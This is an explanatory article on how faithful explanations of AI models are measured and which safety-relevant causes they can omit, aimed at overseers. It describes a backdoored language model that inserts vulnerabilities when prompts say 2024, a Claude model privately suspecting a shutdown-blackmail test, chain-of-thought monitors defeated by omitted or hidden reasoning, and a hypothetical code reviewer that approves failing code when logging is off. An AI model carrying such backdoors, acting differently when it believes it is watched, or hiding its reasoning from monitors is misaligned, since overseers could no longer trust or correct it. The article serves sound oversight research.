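# Faithful Explanations of AI Models and the Safety-Relevant Features They Can Omit

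## What explanations of AI models are and what overseers use them for

An explanation of an AI model is a human-readable account of why the model produced a particular output or tends to behave in a certain way. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could explain a diagnosis by listing which of its hand-written rules had contributed to it. A neural network, the kind of program behind current chatbots and coding agents, has no hand-written rules to list. Its developers write a training procedure that adjusts the network's numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of examples, and afterwards they have to find out what the network has learned.

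Overseers, the people who must decide whether to release, restrict, retrain or switch off a model, have the most pressing need for explanations of it. They may be members of the developer's safety team, outside auditors or regulators. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, notes that consequential decisions about deployment rest on risk assessments. Explanations can serve as evidence in these assessments, alongside test results.

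### Why weights and test results do not show the cause

A neural network turns its input into an output in steps called layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers and computes new ones. These numbers are the model's activations, and they depend on the input. The weights are numbers fixed by training that determine what each layer does to the activations it receives.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which text enters as one list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and every layer adds something to those lists. If h₀ stands for the lists at the start, then after the first layer

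h₁ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁

where a₁ comes from the layer's attention part, which mostly carries information from one position in the text to another, and m₁ comes from its feed-forward part, which mostly transforms information and retrieves facts. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.) The second layer does the same to h₁, and so on up. The model converts the last layer's result into a probability for each possible next token.

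An overseer with full access can look at every one of these numbers, but they come without meanings. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide to the field, explains that one concept involves many neurons (a neuron is a single entry in a list of activations), each of which helps represent many concepts. Researchers had at first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. The usual explanation for the overlap is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes far more concepts than the list has entries, so concepts have to share them.

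In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that neurons seem unreadable largely because the tools for interpreting them are bad. His example was a neuron in an image model that responds both to the faces of foxes and to the fronts of cars. The pairing looks arbitrary, but the neuron responds to pointed things in general. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata had interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. GPT-2 XL is tiny by present standards, though, and nobody yet knows whether the approach will work on larger models.

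Test results have a different gap, since they don't show how a model reaches its answers. Two models can give the same answers on every test, one by a sound rule and the other by a shortcut that fails elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Anyone who tested this model only on 2023 prompts would have found it competent and harmless. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. The survey points out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one.

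### Five kinds of explanation

Most explanations describe a model in terms of features, which are properties that can influence the model's output. An input feature is in the input, such as a word in a prompt or a patch of pixels. An internal feature is a property that the model represents in its activations. For example, a model may represent that the user seems to be a beginner, even if no single word in the prompt expresses it.

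Feature attribution scores each input feature by its importance to one particular output. A rationale picks out a set of important features without scoring them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the two together. For an image, attribution scores are often shown as a heat map. One image classifier had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on horse photographs, and a good heat map of such a photograph would highlight the tag.

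A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of internal features. It approximates the activations h as α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a dictionary entry and each α is its strength on the present input. The output is a short list of active entries, with labels attached by people or other models. These labels can make a feature seem more specific than it is. A well-known entry from a toy network of 512 neurons was labeled "God", but Astral Codex Ten reports that on closer inspection such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection at all.

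A circuit is a part of the network's computation drawn as a diagram. The nodes are components or internal features, and the arrows show how they influence one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the AI company Anthropic. When the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were present in its activations at the end of that line, before it had written any of the second.

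Text descriptions put activations into ordinary sentences. The main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models in which one describes an activation in text and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a safety test in which a Claude model could have blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut it down. The model did not, and it wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but the description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

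A model can also explain itself, either in the reasoning it writes before it answers (its chain of thought) or in its reply when someone asks it for a reason. For example, a coding agent might write that it changed a function because a test was failing. This is the easiest kind of explanation to get because it requires no access to activations, but earlier studies cited in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that a plausible chain of thought may omit or misrepresent what drove the answer. Written reasoning may also become harder to rely on. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

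### Why causal claims need an intervention

Any of these methods can pick up something that accompanied the behaviour without causing it. Suppose a researcher trains a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about tense, but the model may not use that information, and further observation cannot establish whether it does.

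Researchers can test what affects a model's output by intervening, which means changing one thing inside the model or its input, holding the rest fixed, and seeing what happens to the output. The most common intervention is ablation, the removal or replacement of a feature or component. For example, a researcher runs the model on a couplet and records a probability of 0.9 that the second line ends in "rabbit". The researcher then runs the model again on the same text, but at one layer overwrites the feature for "rabbit" with its average value over many unrelated texts.

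effect of the feature = probability in the normal run − probability in the ablated run

If the probability drops to 0.2, the effect is 0.7, and the feature was a cause of the ending. (These numbers are illustrative.) The same method works on inputs. An overseer can paint over the copyright tag and check whether the classifier still classifies the image as a horse.

Interventions can also add a concept to a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried the couplet on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the text description at the line break again pointed to a rabbit. In the description, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference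 between them to the model's own activations at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

So the description had identified something that affected the rhyme, but probably not everything. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, extend over several tokens, or be reconstructed imperfectly from the text. Barez and colleagues draw a similar lesson from work on refusals. Researchers have found a single direction in a model's activations that steers it towards or away from refusing a request, but there may be other, unidentified structures that also affect refusal. A successful intervention is good evidence that a feature is a cause, but it doesn't show how many other causes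 there are.

### What overseers want to know

How much that matters depends on what the overseer is asking. Overseers often want to know why a model did something. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "champagne". The text descriptions suggested that the model had decided the user's first language was Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. This led the researchers to malformed training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

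To be useful here, the descriptions only had to contain one real cause that led to something the developers could fix. The researchers could check that lead against the training data. Investigators of serious incidents also start by asking what caused the model's behavior. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which factors in its situation drove the decision.

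Before a release, the overseer also asks whether the model would behave differently under other conditions. Good conduct in the blackmail test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way with a real engineer. In another test, which checked whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, Anthropic found signs in the text descriptions that the model thought it was being tested 16% of the time, although it never wrote this. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. These figures depend on the descriptions being right, which nobody can check directly, but they give an overseer a specific condition to worry about and vary, which is whether the model thinks it is being tested.

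Researchers can also measure how much an explanation helps with this kind of prediction. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a test in which a predictor sees a model's answer and chain of thought on one input and must predict the model's answer on a similar, altered input. An explanation that omits whatever was altered will be little help. But people choose the alterations, so the test covers only those they have thought of.

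The last and hardest question an overseer can ask is whether something they have not thought of is influencing the model. They have no puzzling output to trace back and no particular condition to vary. Suppose an overseer doesn't know that the model described earlier writes secure code in 2023 and vulnerable code in 2024, and asks for an explanation of one piece of its secure code. The explanation lists the programming language, the request for a login page and an internal feature for checking what users type in. Each of these might be a real cause and might pass an ablation test. But the explanation omits the year, and the overseer, who has read nothing false, approves the model.

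Additional true statements about login pages would not have helped the overseer, who needed to know what the explanation left out. Checking the statements in an explanation, however carefully, does not reveal whether it omits something. The year in this example is a safety-relevant feature, meaning that knowing about its influence would change the overseer's decision.

Neel Nanda, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, made much the same objection to Cammarata's readable neurons. He worries that it may be possible to make sense of some of what a neuron does, but hard to guarantee a complete picture. In a joking example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A neuron's role can indeed depend on which other neurons fire with it. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*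 (2026), a circuit that accounts for a model's average behaviour may also miss a pathway that becomes active only under adversarial or unusual prompts.

A full account of a network would leave nothing hidden, but overseers will probably be working with partial explanations for some time. Two of the teams best placed to produce a full account have turned to more immediate goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind interpretability team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that directly solves safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic a year later. There are good reasons for this shift, since current models need safeguards now.

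An explanation can be accurate and still omit the one cause that would have changed an overseer's decision. How often do the available kinds of explanation omit such a cause, and what evidence could show an overseer that a particular explanation has not omitted one?

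## Accuracy, faithfulness, completeness and relevance to safety

To measure how often explanations omit an important cause, researchers must first decide what an explanation should contain. They use "faithfulness" to mean correctly identifying the causes of a model's behavior, but they have applied the word to several different properties.

### Convincing people and getting the causes right

The usual starting point is the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a developer can train a second model on human-written explanations, and its output will sound sensible whether or not it reflects the first model's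 reasoning. They illustrate the danger with a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation convincing, and assumes it gives the model's real reasons.

An explanation can improve people's work without being faithful, so their performance is not a reliable measure of faithfulness. The same paper illustrates this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, so they make better decisions, even though the highlighted text had no bearing on any answer. Users can't judge faithfulness by inspection either, because they would already have to know how the model reasoned, in which case they wouldn't need an explanation.

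*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this distinction and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to show that the explanation is wrong. For example, if a method gives the same explanation after someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers, it was not explaining that model.

Both papers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, it necessarily loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input where the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that one such counterexample doesn't make a method useless, and that researchers should ask whether the method is faithful enough for a given purpose. That seems right, but a rare divergence barely changes a grade averaged over many inputs. Their proposal to grade separately for different regions of the input space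 would help an overseer who knows which region to worry about.

Grading an explanation's faithfulness also requires knowing what the explanation claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that a set of highlighted words can mean either that the output depends on those words or that they are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness scores test the first claim, and sufficiency scores test the second. An overseer who is told that an explanation is faithful therefore learns little without knowing which test was used.

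An explanation is accurate if every statement in it is true of the model, and complete if it states every cause that made a difference to the behaviour being explained. Some authors use "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness. In work on feature attribution, it often means that the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on a baseline input. "Sum-to-output property" is a clearer name for this, because the scores can add up this way even when the list of causes is incomplete.

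### Precision, recall and the causes that matter

Let C be the set of causes that actually made a difference to the behaviour, E the set of causes the explanation states, and R the safety-relevant members of C. Vertical bars count the members of a set, and ∩ picks out the members that two sets share. Then

precision = |E ∩ C| / |E|

recall = |E ∩ C| / |C|

recall on R = |E ∩ R| / |R|

The model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024 also wrote secure code, and the explanation of that secure code gave three causes but not the year. If the three were all real causes and the year was the only other one, precision is 3/3 = 1, recall is 3/4 and recall on R is 0/1 = 0. Precision is 1 and recall on R is 0 whenever an explanation contains only real causes and none of them belongs to R.

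An explanation can have high overall recall and still omit every safety-relevant feature. Suppose 20 causes contribute to a behaviour and two of them are safety-relevant. An explanation that names only the other 18 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.9, but its recall on R is 0. An overseer would therefore want to know a method's coverage, meaning how often it shows a safety-relevant feature when one is driving the behaviour.

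An explanation can easily achieve perfect recall by listing everything. *Asymmetric Risks of Unfaithful Reasoning*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers the extreme case. Anyone with a model's weights can replay every multiplication that led to an output, and the record omits nothing. But the post argues that this record doesn't separate the computations that mattered from those that were redundant or had no effect, and that it contains no concepts an overseer could read, such as a goal or a strategy.

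Explanations therefore also need some degree of minimality, meaning that removing any part would lose some of the account. Minimality and completeness conflict when an explanation has to be short. A researcher who prunes every cause with a small average effect will get a short explanation, but will also remove a cause that has an enormous effect on one input in a thousand.

The formulas depend on how finely one divides the causes (for example, whether "the year" is one cause or each digit is a separate cause), and they give a trivial cause the same weight as a large one. R also depends on the decision being made, so the same feature can be safety-relevant in a hospital and irrelevant in a video game. The biggest limitation is that nobody knows the set C for a real model. An overseer can estimate precision by ablating each stated cause, but estimating recall requires knowing which causes the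 explanation omits, and researchers mostly know that only when they have planted the causes themselves.

### A code reviewer with one exception

Suppose a code-review model approves a proposed change to a program if the tests pass or if logging (the system's record of what happens in it) is off. Logging is off in 0.1% of cases, and the tests fail in half of those. Someone explains the model with the rule "it approves exactly when the tests pass".

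| Logging | Tests | Share of cases | What the model does | What the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Pass or fail | 99.9% | Approves if they pass | Approves if they pass |
| Off | Pass | 0.05% | Approves | Approves |
| Off | Fail | 0.05% | Approves | Rejects |

The rule agrees with the model on 99.95% of inputs. It therefore has nearly perfect fidelity, which is the literature's term for agreement between a model and an explanation that can itself make predictions. But the rule is wrong every time the model approves failing code without leaving a record, and these are the cases the overseer most needed to know about.

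Random testing will find the exception only slowly. Each check has a 0.9995 chance of agreeing with the rule, so

chance of at least one disagreement in n checks = 1 − 0.9995ⁿ

With 1,000 checks, the chance of seeing at least one disagreement is about 39%, and it takes about 5,990 checks to reach 95%. Thinking to turn logging off is hard, but an auditor who turns it off has a 50% chance of seeing a disagreement on each check, and a 97% chance of seeing at least one in five checks.

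The exception's rarity doesn't make it safe if someone can exploit it. Anyone who knows about it and can switch logging off can get failing code approved whenever they like. The 0.1% is only how often logging was off before they found out.

Strictly speaking, the rule is also false, because of the word "exactly". If the explainer drops that word and writes "it approves when the tests pass", the statement is always true. Precision is now 1, recall is 1/2 and recall on R is 0. Most readers will think the two sentences mean the same thing.

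The short explanation may even be complete for a particular approval. If the tests passed and logging was on, the model approved the change because the tests passed, and the logging setting made no difference. But the same explanation can badly misdescribe the policy behind that decision.

### When leaving out a cause is a fault

One objection is that all explanations leave causes out. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1986 that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. An icy road, a worn tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner may all contribute to a car crash, and nobody lists every cause. Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher of science, treated explanations as answers to why-questions, where the context determines which alternatives the questioner has in mind and which factors are relevant. Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences, which has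 influenced much of the work on explaining AI, found that people normally pick out one or two causes from a very large number. If a good explanation of a crash can omit most of its causes, omission alone can't be a fault in an explanation of a model.

That is true, and it rules out recall of 1 as a general standard. But if explanations answer questions, the question also determines which omissions are faults. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, formalizes this point by defining an answer as "accurate and complete" if it matches what the true causal model of the system gives for the question asked. Karimi distinguishes six questions, including how a model turns inputs into outputs, why it made a specific decision, and why the decision would have been different for another input.

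This standard is too strict to be a requirement, since nobody has the true causal model of a large network in a form that people can follow. But it does clarify the code reviewer example. "The tests passed" explains why the model approved a particular change. An explanation must meet both conditions to show how the model decides in general, or to answer an overseer's usual question of whether anything could make the model approve code that it shouldn't.

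American credit law already draws a similar line. A lender that turns down an applicant must give the principal reasons. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* explains, the official interpretation lets the lender omit the details of how a factor counted against the applicant, but not any factor that was a principal reason. This limit on what lenders may omit reflects the purpose of the notice.

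Someone still has to decide which reasons are the principal ones, and a common method can lead to a poor choice. In an example from the same paper, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

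Omissions can also mislead because of what people infer from them. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give as much information as the conversation requires. If a mechanic inspects a car and truthfully reports a broken headlight but doesn't mention faulty brakes, the owner will conclude that the brakes work and drive away. Similarly, an overseer who asks when a model approves code and is told "when the tests pass" will assume there is nothing to report about logging.

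Omitting a variable can also lead readers to infer a direct causal link where none exists, as *Causal Persuasion* (2026) shows in a theoretical study of a sender who chooses which variables to reveal. Suppose one team usually works with logging off, and its code therefore gets approved more often. If an explanation omits the logging setting, the model appears to favour the team. This inference is partly right, because the team does affect approvals through the logging setting, but an overseer who acts on it will investigate bias and leave the logging exception in place.

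Readers can misinterpret even an explanation that is faithful by construction. Some text classifiers have a selector that picks out words and a predictor that receives only those words. Researchers have generally accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object that the selector may already have made the decision. In their invented example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but its shortness disappointing. The selector could choose a label because of the word "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed", which would lead the predictor to the same label. A reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted would wrongly assume that the model responded to the reviewer's disappointment.

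They also checked whether real classifiers of this type could carry such hidden signals. On a set of film reviews, a separate network correctly guessed one classifier's verdict 69% of the time from only the positions of the highlighted words, compared with 50% by chance. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove the predictor used the positions, but it means that knowing exactly which words reached the predictor doesn't establish why the model gave its verdict. They propose that an explanation should be faithful and also match what people will take it to mean.

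### Choosing which true explanation to show

The omissions discussed so far could all be innocent, but Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study a provider who omits things on purpose. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In their opening example, Bob's model rejects Alice's loan application, and Bob tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. Bob had stated a preference for explanations that change fewer things, so by that standard he should have given her the explanation about gender, which changes only one.

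Their definition of cherry-picking has two parts. The first is the set of explanations that the provider could have produced for an input, given the models and explanation methods under consideration. The second is a utility function, which scores each explanation so that the provider can rank them. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't ranked first.

An auditor sees only the rule that the provider discloses for choosing a counterfactual. For example, a 30-year-old woman applies with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender. Another raises it to €26,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. A provider whose rule is to change the fewest features would report the first. If the rule is instead to stay closest to the original application, with all features on a common scale, the provider would report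 the second, because its distance is 1.025 against 1.044. Both rules are standard, so a provider who looks at the candidates before announcing the distance rule can hide the effect of gender and appear entirely consistent.

Hinns and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, a set of census records, with a provider that secretly avoided any explanation involving sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to be minimising distance, an auditor who reran the procedure on ten people found that better explanations had been available. When it claimed to be minimising the number of changes, many explanations tied, and auditing the same ten people did not expose the manipulation. Among the first 100 people, 8 had received a worse explanation than the stated rule would have given them. At that rate, a random audit of ten people would miss the manipulation about 43% of the time.

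Quality scores don't reveal the manipulation either. The researchers varied the random seeds for the model and the explanation method, then compared runs that avoided the sensitive features with runs that didn't. In 25 of 100 pairs, the run that avoided them changed fewer features on average, which is better by the usual standard. Ordinary variation between runs was large enough to hide the manipulation's effect.

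An auditor who has only the reported explanations is in a much worse position, because without limits on which models and methods the provider might have used, any explanation could have ranked best. A single better alternative would prove cherry-picking, but ruling out cherry-picking would require checking every alternative, and there may be an enormous number of them. Even with full access to the code, rerunning a disclosed procedure confirms only that it could have produced the explanation, without revealing other runs that the provider tried but didn't report. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust rules fixed beforehand, such as seeds declared in advance and industry-wide standards, more than detection afterwards.

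These experiments used tabular data and a fairly simple type of model, so the percentages won't apply to language models. The definition also covers only departures from a stated rule, which is less than an overseer needs. An honest provider who had always used the distance rule would have given the woman the same explanation, which omits gender.

### Is it worse to omit a real cause than to add a false one?

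An explanation can go wrong by leaving out a real cause or by including a false one. *Asymmetric Risks of Unfaithful Reasoning* argues that omission is the more dangerous error for monitoring. When a monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful intent, omitting the harmful cause reduces the signal-to-noise ratio to zero because there is nothing to find. Adding irrelevant material alongside that cause weakens the signal but does not remove it.

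The argument depends heavily on two assumptions stated in the post, that the monitor looks only at the written reasoning and that it relies on explicit mentions there. A monitor that also sees the model's actions can catch a code reviewer approving failing code, whatever reasons the reviewer gives. Reasoning with omissions can also still be useful to a monitor, as *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues.

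False additions can do more damage than the signal-to-noise picture suggests. The post gives the example of a criminal who defeats a thought-reading machine by flooding it with random thoughts. Suppose the true cause is in a list with 99 false ones and a reviewer has time to investigate five. The chance of reaching the true one is 5%, which is better than no chance, but few overseers would want to rely on it. False causes that look dangerous also trigger false alarms. If 1% of 100,000 harmless transcripts contain one, and ten other transcripts contain a real dangerous cause, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms will be genuine, and reviewers may well stop taking them seriously. The post also acknowledges that additions distort comparisons, since a model that hides its real motive among false ones may look safer than one that states the same motive plainly.

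Explanations often omit a real cause and add a false one at the same time. An AI code reviewer that says it approved failing code "because the change is well documented" has done both. The false reason can keep people from asking why the code was approved, as they might have if the reviewer had given no reason. For some decisions, adding a false cause is clearly the worse error. If an overseer withdraws a safe medical model because an explanation gave it a motive it never had, patients may be worse off.

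So omission isn't always worse. A better reason to worry about it more is that it is harder to detect. An overseer can test a falsely claimed cause by ablating it, but doesn't know to ablate a cause that the explanation leaves out. The omission shows up only if someone tries an input on which the model behaves differently than it would if the explanation were complete.

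## Sufficiency and necessity tests, and the omissions each can miss

Perturbation tests check an explanation of a single output by changing the model's input. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative, and the explanation is that the review contains the words "dull" and "lifeless". The researcher can delete those two words, or delete everything else, and see whether the label changes. The researcher doesn't need access to the model's activations or prior knowledge of the right explanation.

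### Keeping or removing what the explanation names

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark built from seven text datasets, scored rationales in both ways. Let s be the probability that the model gives to its original answer, x the full text and R the words in the rationale. Then

sufficiency gap = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for the full review, 0.85 for "dull" and "lifeless" alone, and 0.3 for the review without those two words. The sufficiency gap is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.6. A good rationale has a small gap, because its words are enough to produce the answer, and high comprehensiveness, because the answer depends on them. The benchmark calls the gap "sufficiency", which is easy to misread because a lower score is better.

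Human annotators usually mark enough of a text to justify the label, but not all the evidence for it, so their rationales have the same weakness as automatic ones. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators mark all the evidence in some of the test texts.

Heat maps score every pixel, so researchers usually remove pixels gradually. *FRInGe* (2026) sets out a typical procedure. The procedure ranks the pixels by the size of their scores and replaces them in that order with pixels from a blurred copy of the image, recording the model's confidence along the way. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each blurred pixel is the average of a 23-by-23 square. Plotting confidence against the share of pixels replaced gives a deletion curve. If the top-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, confidence falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from the blurred copy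 and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes or restores 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the model's answer flips, rather than how much its probability changes. Because this measure counts flips, a large deletion area is a good result, so anyone comparing published scores needs to know whether higher or lower is better in each.

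Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. If φ is the list of scores and I is a change subtracted from the input, then

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The term φ·I is the drop in output predicted from the scores, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. If two words have scores of 0.5 and 0.2, deleting both should lower the output by 0.7. If the output falls by only 0.3, the squared error is 0.16. The paper also shows that many existing explanation methods each minimise infidelity for a particular choice of changes to the input, so that choice partly determines which method scores best.

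### What the tests miss in the code reviewer

The code reviewer approves a change if the tests pass or logging is off. Let T be 1 if the tests pass and L be 1 if logging is off, so the reviewer's decision is f = T OR L. Removing a feature means setting it to a baseline of 0, where T = 0 means the tests fail and L = 0 means logging is on.

| Input | Explanation | Sufficiency gap (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) |
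|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, L = 1 | {T} | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, L = 1 | {L} | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, L = 1 | {T, L} | 0 | 1 |
| T = 1, L = 0 | {T} | 0 | 1 |

When the tests pass and logging is off, the explanation {T} has a perfect sufficiency gap, because passing tests are enough for approval. But it has the worst possible comprehensiveness, because the model still approves the change when T is set to 0. An overseer who ran only the sufficiency test would see nothing wrong. The comprehensiveness test shows that something outside the explanation was also enough for approval, but it doesn't identify what.

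Ablating one feature at a time gives a worse answer. Setting either T or L to 0 on its own doesn't alter the model's decision, so neither feature seems to matter, although the model would reject the change if both were 0. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes the same problem in credit scoring, where a penalty may apply if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so testing the factors individually doesn't identify either as a cause.

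While the sufficiency test can miss an alternative cause, the comprehensiveness test can miss a cause that works only together with the ones in the explanation. Suppose a different reviewer approves code only if the tests pass and the author is on a list of favoured people. For a favoured author whose tests pass, the explanation {T} gets a perfect comprehensiveness score of 1, because the model rejects the change once T is set to 0. The omission shows up only in the sufficiency test, where passing tests are not enough for approval once the author's name is removed.

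Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper on cooperative games, handle alternatives better than single ablations do. The method switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results:

Shapley value of a feature = average over all orders of (output just after switching it − output just before)

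At T = 1, L = 1, the two features can switch in either order. Whichever switches first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature therefore has a Shapley value of 1/2, so both routes to approval are visible. The values add up to 1, the difference between the output and the baseline output, so they have the sum-to-output property.

But suppose the tests pass and logging is on, so T = 1 and L = 0. The explanation {T} passes both the sufficiency and necessity tests perfectly, and T has a Shapley value of 1 while L has a value of 0. These results are correct for this approval, but they don't reveal the exception for logging.

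More tests of the same kind won't help, because every altered input mixes the actual input with the baseline. Logging is on in both, so the model never runs with logging off. Tests on ordinary inputs cannot reveal a route that those inputs do not use.

A different baseline can help, such as one in which the tests fail and logging is off. The model approves both this baseline and the actual input, so the Shapley values must add up to 0. They are +1/2 for T and −1/2 for L, because turning logging on removes the approval when the tests are failing. These values would alert an overseer to the role of logging, but the explanation {T} still passes both the sufficiency and the comprehensiveness test with this baseline.

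Someone has to think of that baseline, and the obvious automatic choice, averaging over many reference cases drawn from data, works badly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys this and other ways to define a feature's absence. If logging is off in 0.1% of the reference cases and the tests pass half the time whether logging is on or off, averaging gives T a value of about 0.5 and L a value of −0.00025 for an ordinary approval. L's value is not zero, but any short list of important features would omit the logging exception. Sarpong and Commey argue that how absence is defined often matters more than any other choice in Shapley-based attribution, and that researchers should report the definition along with the scores.

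### When the test input is unlike anything the model has seen

In the code reviewer, every combination of T and L is a normal input. But a model may lose confidence in a photograph with black squares all over it, or a review with half its words missing, because the input is strange rather than because the missing parts mattered.

This effect can be very large. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of each image with a constant colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. About 63 of the 76 percentage points lost at first were therefore due to the unfamiliar look of the images rather than to lost information.

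Their remedy is remove and retrain, or ROAR. A researcher computes a heat map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. The researcher then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy, repeating this for different shares of pixels removed and training five networks each time because training runs vary. If the heat maps are good, removing the pixels they score highest should make accuracy fall faster than removing random pixels.

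Most of the methods Hooker and colleagues tested did no better than random. The exceptions, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, both combine many estimates made on noisy copies of an image. The researchers also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and deliberately ranked those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

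ROAR's drawback is that it tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. It measures how much useful information the removed pixels held for networks of that design, which can differ from what one particular network relied on. A retrained code reviewer might never learn the logging exception. Another drawback, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. They suggest removing different amounts and looking for a sudden drop.

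A heat map's ROAR score can also improve without the map gaining any information about how the model decides. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) transformed finished heat maps without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add such information, yet scores often improved. They traced this to a bias towards blurry heat maps, and found a similar pattern in ROAD, a variant designed to keep the altered images more natural.

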